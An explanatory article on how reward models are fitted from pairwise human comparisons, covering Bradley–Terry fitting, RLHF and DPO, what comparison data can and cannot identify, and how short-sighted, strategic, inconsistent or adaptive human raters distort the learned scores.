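# Learning a rater's values from pairwise comparisons when the rater is short-sighted, strategic or adaptive

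## How comparisons are turned into a reward model

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a way of training an AI system on human judgement when nobody can write a formula for good work. A rater sees two of the system's outputs and says which is better. Engineers collect many such answers, fit a statistical model that gives every output a score, and train the system to produce outputs that score well. Chatbot developers use the method for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test can mark either poem correct, but a reader can still prefer one. The fitted score represents what raters value only as well as their answers reflect their values.

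*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how a simulated robot, Hopper, learned to do backflips from a person's comparisons. There was no ready measure of a good backflip, so the person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. Suppose clip A shows the robot tipping backwards, clip B shows it hopping on the spot, and the rater picks A. The program stores the pair with the answer. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to each moment of each clip, and the program adjusts the network so that the numbers in A tend to add up to more than the numbers in B. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy by trial and error to earn more of the predicted reward. The robot's new movements supply new clips for the rater to compare. After 900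 comparisons, in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

The rater has to keep comparing behavior throughout training. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. The program also selected pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. A rater's answers therefore affect both the system's later behavior and which pairs the rater is shown later.

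### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from "A beat B" to a number, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When A and B have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. For video clips, Christiano and his co-authors defined r as the sum of the predicted rewards within the clip, weighting every moment equally.

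Fitting means finding the scores under which the recorded answers were most probable. For a whole set of comparisons, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

ℓ(r) = Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose raters compare A with B a hundred times and choose A in 73 of them. Let d be the unknown gap in reward between A and B. The log-likelihood is 73 ln σ(d) + 27 ln σ(−d), and its slope, 73 − 100σ(d), is zero when σ(d) = 0.73. The estimated gap is therefore d = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. This estimate is still fairly uncertain after a hundred answers, with a standard error of about 0.23 and a plausible range of roughly 0.55 to 1.44.

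Each answer in this calculation records only which output the rater preferred. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is (Anthropic used an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude), but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting. The size of the estimated gap between two outputs then depends entirely on how often raters choose each one. If they chose A a hundred times out of a hundred, the estimate would grow without limit, because a larger gap would always fit the data better.

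The estimate also depends on what the modeller assumes about the rater's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the right choice is obvious. Under that assumption, the same 73 wins in 100 imply a gap of about 1.13.

With more than two outputs, the model puts them all on a single scale, so the gaps between their scores add. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then under the model A must beat C 88% of the time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a real taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 3 in 46 of 63 direct comparisons, or 73%. The joint fit to all 372 comparisons predicts 43.7 wins instead of 46, a gap nearer 0.8 than 1, because each version's single score must also account for its results against the others.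 Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but their fitted scores predict that tasters would pick version 3 about 62% of the time. Bradley tested the fit and found no reason to doubt the model here, and he reported that it usually fits data from food and consumer testing well. When it failed, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked.

With language models, nobody collects a hundred answers on every pair of replies, so the reward model is a neural network that computes a score from the text of the prompt and the reply. What it learns from one pair carries over to similar text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it is not obvious why a model designed for matches among players should work when each reply is compared with so few others. No such fit can reveal the absolute level of the scores, because adding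 the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores matches the real choice frequencies, the fit gives the closest match, with most weight on the pairs that raters compared most often.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley–Terry formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley, who had come to the problem through taste testing, and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of deriving it. One derivation, from psychology, assumes that each option gives the judge a sensation equal to its score plus a random disturbance, and that the judge names the option with the stronger sensation. If the disturbances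 follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is a rival model developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which behaves very similarly in practice. Researchers had trained machines on human rankings before 2017, mostly on small problems. Christiano and his colleagues then applied the approach to deep neural networks.

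### From scores to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for the whole procedure. For language models it usually has three stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Developers first train a language model on examples of good replies. They then sample pairs of replies from it, ask raters to compare them, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally they train the policy to maximise

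average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy from the first stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring replies. β sets how strict the penalty is.

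The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the original probability of each reply y by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If A and B from the earlier example are the only possible replies and start out equally likely, a score gap of 1 makes the trained policy produce A 73% of the time at β = 1, the same share as the raters' votes. At β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%. A small β can therefore make the system almost always produce a reply that only a mild majority of raters preferred. If the reward model gets the sign of a small gap wrong, the system can almost always produce the worse reply.

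Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs the same algebra in reverse. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores also follow from the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss function written directly in terms of the policy. For a comparison in which the rater chose A over B, it is

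−ln σ(β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))).

Training on this loss raises the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Developers don't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering in short dialogues.

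With a separate reward model, developers can examine what a system is aiming at apart from how well it performs, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) counts as an advantage. DPO makes this harder because developers have to work out the implied scores from two policies. DPO is also still vulnerable to bad assumptions about raters, since it fits the Bradley–Terry model to the same answers, and any misleading answers affect the policy directly.

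### Four assumptions, and the raters who break them

The formula assumes fixed preferences, since r(A) does not change over time. An adaptive rater breaks this assumption because her standards, knowledge or way of answering change during the interaction. Someone new to wine may prefer a sweet bottle in January and find it cloying by June. If a rater picks A in 73 of her first hundred comparisons and in 50 of her next hundred, pooling all two hundred gives a reward gap of about 0.47, which matches neither her earlier preference (0.99) nor her current one (zero). Lambert describes drift during and after labelling as a normal feature of preference data. The system may itself cause the drift if its outputs change her mind.

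The fit also assumes honest answers. A strategic rater chooses answers for their effect on later questions, on payments or on the trained system. For example, a flatmate who slightly prefers pizza to curry might vote for pizza almost every Friday because she has worked out that the others will soon stop suggesting curry. If honest voting would give pizza 73 votes in 100 and she gives it 95, the estimated gap between the two rises from about 1 to about 2.9. She does prefer pizza, but the strength of her preference is estimated from how consistently she chooses it, so the estimate is too high. When several raters share one system, each may have a reason to exaggerate like this. Raters may also answer strategically for unselfish reasons. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, describes a user who picks the more challenging of two replies to teach the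 system something.

Using the score as a training target also assumes that the rater considers all the consequences, though this assumption is harder to see in the formula. r(A) represents what A is worth only if the rater weighs everything A leads to. Leike and colleagues argue that reward modelling spares people from tracing a result back to the actions that caused it, since they only have to evaluate outcomes, but this requires the outcome to be available to evaluate. A rater with myopic judgement gives too little weight to consequences outside the moment or segment shown, like a tenant who picks a flat on a sunny afternoon without asking about the heating.

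Finally, the log-likelihood adds up comparisons as if their errors were independent. If ten friends at a table choose between two desserts and most of them agree with whoever speaks first, ten such tables yield a hundred answers but not much more than ten separate judgements. With only ten independent judgements, the standard error in the worked example would grow from 0.23 to about 0.7, and the data would no longer be enough to tell whether A is better than B. This can happen even when no rater is dishonest or short-sighted. A shared habit, such as always favouring the longer reply, is worse because it biases every answer in the same direction, and adding raters with the same habit doesn't reduce the bias.

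### Two senses of "myopic"

Papers on this subject use "myopic" in two different senses. Myopic judgement is a fault in how a rater evaluates outputs. A myopic respondent is a rater who ignores how today's answer will affect later questions or the trained system. For example, a shopper at a tasting stand is a myopic respondent if she names the juice she likes without considering what the shop will stock next month. She may still be an excellent judge of juice, including how it will make her feel an hour later.

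Myopic judgement harms learning. Suppose reply A is worth 1 point more than reply B at first because it is more pleasant to read, but its advice leaves the reader 2 points worse off next week. Overall, A is worse by 1 point. Raters who considered both effects would choose A about 27% of the time, while raters who consider only the pleasantness choose it about 73% of the time. The fitted gap is then near +1 instead of −1. More comparisons only narrow the error bars around the wrong number, and with a low β the system makes the mistake almost every time.

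Short-sightedness in a rater can help. A rater who gives no thought to the effects of her answers has no motive to distort them, so they can be taken as reports of what she prefers. Christiano and colleagues used raters in roughly this position for most of their robot tasks in 2017. The contractors knew nothing of the algorithm, read a task description of one or two sentences, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 such comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. This shows that raters can supply useful data without understanding the training process, though it does not prove that the contractors' ignorance caused the result.

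A rater who thinks ahead can sometimes do better still. Stanford presents this case through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The person may gain by giving an instructive answer instead of the one that is best at that moment, because a machine that has learned more about the goal gets more reward later. This works only if the machine interprets the answer as teaching. A system that simply fits the Bradley–Terry model will treat it as an ordinary preference, so any deliberate exaggeration will end up in the scores.

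## What a set of comparisons can and cannot reveal

With enough answers, the error bars around an estimated score gap shrink to almost nothing. But raters with different values can make exactly the same choices, in which case no number of further answers will show which values a rater holds. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between scores are identifiable, but comparisons alone don't show whether those scores are what the rater actually values.

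### Zero points and scales

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, but this does no harm. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require the scores to sum to zero. This settles the scores only if the comparisons link all the items. If diners compare soups only with soups and cakes only with cakes, adding 5 to every soup's score doesn't change how well the scores fit the data. The same problem arises with language models when raters only compare replies to the same prompt. A reward model will still score every reply, but the comparisons don't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

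The scale of the scores causes more trouble. In the general form that Shah and colleagues study, the chance of preferring A to B depends on

(score of A − score of B) / s,

where s is the amount of noise in the rater's choices. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives the same 73% as a gap of 3 with noise of 3. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets s to 1 without comment.

A rater's choices don't show whether a small gap between two scores reflects a weak preference or erratic choosing. For one rater this doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters when several people's scores are added up. Say Maya picks the quiet office over the sunny one 73% of the time, and Tom picks the sunny one 95% of the time. A fit that treats them as equally erratic puts the gap between the offices at about 1 for Maya and 2.9 for Tom, so the sunny office wins. If Maya is actually three times as erratic as Tom, the same choices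 imply that her real gap is nearly 3, and the quiet office wins narrowly.

### Different values, same answers

Now take a rater who misreads the form and clicks on the worse output whenever she means the better one. Her chance of choosing A is

σ(r(B) − r(A)) = σ((−r(A)) − (−r(B))),

which is exactly the formula for a careful rater whose values are −r. If A is worth 1 point more to her than B, engineers will see her choose A about 27% of the time and estimate a gap of −1.

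The same holds for less extreme misreports. Let θ stand for a rater's values. If she answers as if her values were θ′, then every possible set of answers has the same probability as it would have from an honest rater with values θ′. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, makes the consequence plain:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio.

If a pretender answers exactly as an honest θ′ rater would, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. Someone who starts out thinking that the honest rater is nine times as likely as the pretender will still think so after a million answers. The pretender may be misreporting deliberately, or she may have ignored next week's consequences without noticing. Other misreports are easier to detect. For example, a rater who always clicks on the left-hand output will contradict herself when the outputs swap sides,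 and no set of values would explain that.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, work out what remains hidden when raters share a bias. Their method extends direct preference optimization by giving each rater k a number b_k for how much she favours some declared attribute, such as length. When only one of two replies is long, she prefers it with probability

σ(r(long) + b_k − r(short)).

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the difference between any two raters' biases but not the average bias. The proof requires that shared comparisons link the raters, directly or through others. The average remains unknown because subtracting 1 from every rater's bias and adding 1 to the reward of every long reply leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Suppose Ana's bias towards long replies is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5. The data can show that Ana's bias is 1 point higher than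 Ben's, but biases of 0.5 and −0.5 would fit just as well if the reward for long replies were 1 point higher.

Someone therefore has to choose the offset, and the choice has large effects. Moving an offset c from the biases into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of producing the attribute by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training.

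Ferrara and colleagues tested this on replies signed with first names, using sixty simulated raters who on average favoured names coded as women's and names coded as Black. Ordinary DPO raised the policy's use of each favoured kind of name from about half the time to between 96% and 99% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. The default was the right choice here because the researchers had planted the bias and started from a nearly balanced policy. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added. It is hard to say whether half was the right amount, since longer answers are sometimes better.

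### Inferring values from irrational behaviour

The same problem arises when values are inferred from any behaviour, not just comparisons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and must infer both R and p from it. Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

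Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a rater's choices fails, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. She might want nothing and just behave this way, she might want only to do whatever she is doing, or she might always choose what she likes least. Each of these takes hardly more words than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to say which of her habits are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

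That last step is open to doubt. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by using her real aims and biases. The absurd accounts would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain that program. The reversed account is harder to dismiss. Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner adds only a few bits to the program, and the usual simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the flip adds three bits, the odds against the reversed values are only eight to one, and watching her for longer won't increase them.

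Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method of learning people's values needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's aims or reasoning that we can't get from observation. The Bradley–Terry model includes one, because it assumes that a rater is more likely to choose the option they value more, which rules out the reversed rater.

A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a simple normative assumption can pick out even a very complicated reward function, much as a street address picks out a house that would take a book to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some normative assumptions. This is a good answer to the claim that inferring values is hopeless, but someone still has to choose the assumption, and a wrong choice can fit the behaviour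 perfectly.

### Information from outside the comparisons

Engineers can include some questions for which they already know what the rater values, study how her answers depart from those values, and correct for the same errors elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested a version of this by training a neural network to imitate a person's planning on tasks with known rewards. Learning the biases helped a little, but the network planned poorly enough that assuming a simple, slightly wrong model of rationality worked better. The approach also relies on the rater treating the test questions like all the others. A strategic rater who recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and misreport on the rest.

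*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrational behaviour can carry extra information about the reward, provided the model of the irrationality is correct. For example, if engineers know that a person hesitates only over things that matter to her, they can infer that something matters when she hesitates over it.

A rater's behaviour outside the comparisons can also help reveal her values. If she always picks the longer reply but stops reading after the first paragraph when she uses the system herself, she has given some evidence about what she values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, cites a 2021 proof that behaviour in two environments can identify a person's rewards up to a constant if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But such results require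 a known planner, meaning the link between rewards and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when the planner is unknown, even many environments may not help.

Payments change what the rater can gain from each answer. If honest answers earn enough to outweigh the benefit of misreporting, a rater with values θ no longer has a reason to answer like one with values θ′.

Engineers can also rule out implausible values. Nearly everyone would rather pay less rent for the same flat, so a tenant who keeps choosing the more expensive of two identical flats has probably misunderstood the question. This check can catch a rater who reverses all her answers, but not one who exaggerates how much she would pay for a balcony, because some honest people would pay that much.

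### Which pairs to ask about

Even when raters are honest, what we can learn about their values depends on which pairs they compare. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study raters who value each item by a weighted sum of its features. The paper assumes that more of any feature is never worse and that the weights add up to 1. It distinguishes the goal of predicting a rater's answers to new comparisons from the goal of recovering the weights.

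A buyer might judge laptops by battery life and lightness, with weight w on battery life and 1 − w on lightness. If every pair she sees contains one laptop that is better on both counts, she always picks that one. Her next answer is easy to predict, but even after a million honest, error-free answers, w could be anything between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues use pairs of this kind to prove that a learner who can't choose the questions may never recover the weights. A reward model could therefore predict new comparisons perfectly and still go wrong when the policy starts to trade one feature against another.

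A learner that can choose the questions does far better. It can offer the buyer one extra unit of battery life against one extra unit of lightness, and her answer shows whether w is above one half. Each further question halves the remaining range, so after ten questions it is about 0.001 wide. With m features and a permitted error of ε, the number of questions grows roughly as m log(√m/ε). This method requires that the learner can construct any pair it needs and that the rater answers truthfully. One false early answer makes the learner discard the half of the range that contains the true weight, so a rater who understands the procedure can manipulate it.

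If the buyer sometimes makes mistakes, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer, but this takes many repeats when she is almost indifferent between the options. With a score gap of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a split of 52.5% to 47.5%, and it takes about 1,600 repeats for that to be two standard errors from an even split.

Noise can also help a learner who can't choose which pairs the buyer compares. If her slips follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then how often she picks the worse laptop shows how much the difference matters to her, even when one laptop is better on both counts. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier proof that her weights can then be recovered, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, as long as the pairs vary enough in every feature. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed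 shape of the errors, so if that assumption is wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

Choosing which questions to ask also helps in practice, at least when there are few of them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated robot arm learned to carry a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil from demonstrations that neglected some features, such as distance from a person. The robot then asked for comparisons about those features. With few questions, this beat a standard method of choosing informative questions by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the targeted questions also improved what the robot learned, and so did telling people which features to attend to.

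The pattern of links among the compared items matters too. Suppose raters make 900 comparisons among ten essays of nearly equal quality. If they only compare neighbours in a line, with 100 comparisons for each neighbouring pair, the standard error of the gap between the first essay and the last is about 0.6, because the errors accumulate along the line. Spreading the same 900 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs cuts it to about 0.2. Shah and colleagues prove a general bound in which the expected squared error is at most proportional to

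d / (λ₂n),

for d items and n comparisons, where λ₂ measures how tightly the compared pairs link the items.

Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to reward models and add a second factor, the margin, which is the score gap between two items. A small error in the scores is less likely to reverse the ranking of a pair with a large margin. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. The model trained on SHP came second with 78%, ahead of the other two despite their larger margins, apparently because SHP's comparisons were better linked to the test pairs. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single test set labeled by another reward model.

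### When no set of scores fits

When the Bradley–Terry model is false, the choice of pairs also affects the fitted scores. Suppose there are three equal groups of raters, each perfectly consistent. The first group ranks three outputs A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fit gives all three outputs the same score.

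Now let engineers ask about A and B ten times as often as about each other pair. The fitted score of A is then about 0.59 above B's, with C halfway between, so A comes out best. If they had asked most often about B and C instead, B would have come out best. Nobody's preferences differ between the two cases. The closest match in Pukdee and colleagues' result is the set of scores that minimises

Σ (share of comparisons on the pair) × KL(real choice frequency, predicted frequency),

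where KL is the divergence from the RLHF penalty. An imbalance in the questions can therefore decide which output a policy learns to produce.

More data doesn't fix this. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained the model on 131,072 comparisons, first from choices that followed the Bradley–Terry formula and then from choices that violated it. The scores approached the same target in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. They suggest looking at how the pairs were made. The model is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected replies arise independently of each other. If someone produced the chosen reply by editing the rejected one, the model may well be wrong.

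### Whether there is a preference to find

When raters split evenly between A and B, half may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or every rater may be guessing. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases. Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes them, because raters with firm preferences repeat their answers, while guessers do so only half the time.

Few datasets contain such repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that raters' answers often don't reflect real preferences, found two that come close. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used text similarity to find cases where the same person had judged closely matching items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. The figure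 for PluriHarms was 36%, but this overstates the problem, since four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. For the other three pairs, which meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to identical replies. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of these cases. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the sample doesn't show how often raters in general give scores without a real opinion. Scores may also be less stable than choices between two concrete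 replies, and the researchers accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better.

Inconsistent raters affected the overall results in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself, so high ratings may partly cause the consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

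## Raters who look only a few steps ahead

A rater can answer honestly and consistently and still give too little weight to what happens later. Suppose she compares two behaviours that each last two steps. Behaviour A earns +2 and then −5, while behaviour B earns +1 and then 0. If she counts both steps fully, A is worth −3 and B is worth 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model she prefers B with probability σ(4) = 0.98. If she counts the second step at a tenth of its value, A is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and B is still worth 1, so she prefers A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62.

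A learner that assumes full foresight infers from the 62% that A is worth 0.5 points more than B, when A is really worth 4 points less. If the learner already has the right values for the first steps, it can fit her answers only by estimating that A's second step loses 0.5 points instead of 5. A policy trained on these scores with β = 0.1, starting from equal odds, would choose A more than 99% of the time.

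Sometimes the answers reveal the discounting. Suppose the −5 is a collision, and the rater also watches clips that open with one. She counts those collisions in full, so her answers imply a penalty of 5 there and 0.5 in clips where the collision comes second. No single score for a collision fits both sets of answers, and the ratio of the two penalties gives her discount. An ordinary reward model has no term for a discount, so it would fit a penalty somewhere in between. Even a learner that estimates the discount can't determine from comparisons alone whether she is overlooking later harm or cares less about it.

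### Three accounts of how people compare segments

The sum of rewards that Christiano and colleagues used is called the segment's partial return, and most later work has kept it. If r_t is the reward at step t, counting from 0, then

partial return = Σ r_t.

A second account adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that each step counts for less than the one before:

discounted return = Σ γ^t r_t.

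With γ = 1 this equals the partial return, and with γ = 0 only the first step counts. The short-sighted rater above has γ = 0.1.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a third account, in which people judge how good the decisions were. Let V*(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onwards. When actions have predictable results,

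decision regret = V*(start) − (Σ r_t + V*(end)).

This is the best total available at the start, minus the best total still possible once the segment is over. A segment with no mistakes has a regret of zero. The rater tends to choose the segment with less regret:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A).

The accounts disagree when A and B describe a driver's choice about a car repair. In A, the driver enjoys a day out (+2) and then pays for the repair (−5). In B, she has a slightly duller day (+1) and skips the repair, and a week later, after the segment has ended, the car breaks down at a cost of 6. A rater who adds up the rewards in each segment picks B 98% of the time. A rater who judges by regret compares A's −3 with B's 1 − 6 = −5 and picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The rater with γ = 0.1 also leans towards A, but only by luck, because she ignores most of the repair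 bill and all of the breakdown.

Discounting makes no difference when every step earns the same. Knox and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move until it reaches its goal. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both earn −2, so the first account predicts an even split, as does the second for any γ. But the vehicle that drove away has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4, and the third account predicts that 98% of choices will favour the vehicle that moved closer. In games such as chess, every move also earns the same until the end, because nothing is scored before then.

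When luck is involved, the formula for regret has to separate a decision from its result. Let Q*(s, a) be the reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

decision regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

Buying a winning lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one, because the decision was the same. Under the partial return account, buying the winning ticket looks like the better behaviour. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

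Judging by regret requires the rater to know what the best behaviour would have been. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that she may not. They assume instead that she estimates how the system she is watching will carry on. For a segment of L steps, counted from 1, she compares

Σ γ^(k−1) r_k over the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L−1) × (estimated value of the last step and everything after it).

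A delivery van that stops one street from its destination has done well if judged by regret. But a rater who has seen it take the wrong turn at that corner every time may expect little from it. She can judge what the van is likely to do more easily than she can judge the best possible route, but her answer about the same clip could change once the van learns to turn correctly.

Discounting can also shrink earlier rewards instead of later ones. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel published in 2021, tests learning methods on simulated raters. Its "myopic" teacher multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t), so the last step counts fully and the first step counts least, as if the viewer mainly remembered how the clip ended. With γ = 0.1, this teacher values A at 0.2 − 5 = −4.8 and B at 0.1, and prefers B more than 99% of the time. A learning method that works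 with this teacher can handle forgetful raters but may still fail with raters who ignore later penalties.

### How people compared delivery routes

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid for rewards shown as money. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and a roadblock cost 1. A coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. Hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the trip. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes on a 10-by-10 map. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

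Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate each route's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. They scored each predictor by its average −ln(probability given to the actual answer), so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answer a person actually gave. Regret predicted the answers better, but both left most of the variation in individual answers unexplained.

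A second analysis supports regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people favoured the route that had improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were counting consequences outside the clip. This is some evidence against myopic judgement, but the map was small and the destination was always in view, whereas a rater reading medical advice can't see what it will lead to in the same way.

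The researchers also learned rewards from the comparisons under each account and trained the van on them. With about 180 comparisons or more, both accounts led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret account did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to improve the results for partial return. Without that batch, the van trained under partial return drove worse than one moving at random.

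Regret is hard to compute during learning because V* depends on the reward function. Every time the learner adjusts its estimate of the reward, it would have to solve the whole driving task again. Knox and colleagues avoided this by working out in advance where a varied set of policies would lead, then using the best of them to approximate V* for each candidate reward. This worked on a map with six kinds of reward, but they expect it to be harder in complex tasks, where it is less clear which policies to prepare.

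### What unlimited answers would reveal

The unknown zero point of the scores does no harm when a system gives a single reply, but it can do a lot of harm when the length of a task can vary. Suppose the van's true reward is −1 per move, and the learner adds 2 to every move. Any two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so if the rater judges by partial return, every predicted answer stays the same. But a van that loses 1 per move hurries to its destination, while a van that earns 1 per move stays on the road forever. The learner can't tell from comparisons of partial return which van to build. A rater who judges by regret would answer differently in the two cases, because the best route is different.

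Raters who never make a mistake cause another problem for partial return. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble wins 9 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, but if the prize rises to 11, it gains 0.5 and becomes the better choice. A rater who compares outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, since winning is better than playing safe and playing safe is better than losing. Occasional mistakes would help, because their frequency shows how large the differences between outcomes are. A rater who judges by regret distinguishes the two cases without making mistakes, because she prefers the safe action when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11, even if she sees the gamble lose.

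One-step segments add a third gap, because γ then drops out of the partial return and the answers carry no information about it.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret, covering every pair of segments, always identify the best policies. In simulations on 100 random delivery maps, where each account learned from answers generated by its own formula, regret also did better at every dataset size. Both results assume a rater who knows the best course of action from every position. They show that such a rater's answers would be unusually informative, but not that real raters can give them.

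### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, then most systems have learned from a wrong account of their raters, and many of them work well anyway. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The optimal advantage of an action is

advantage(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

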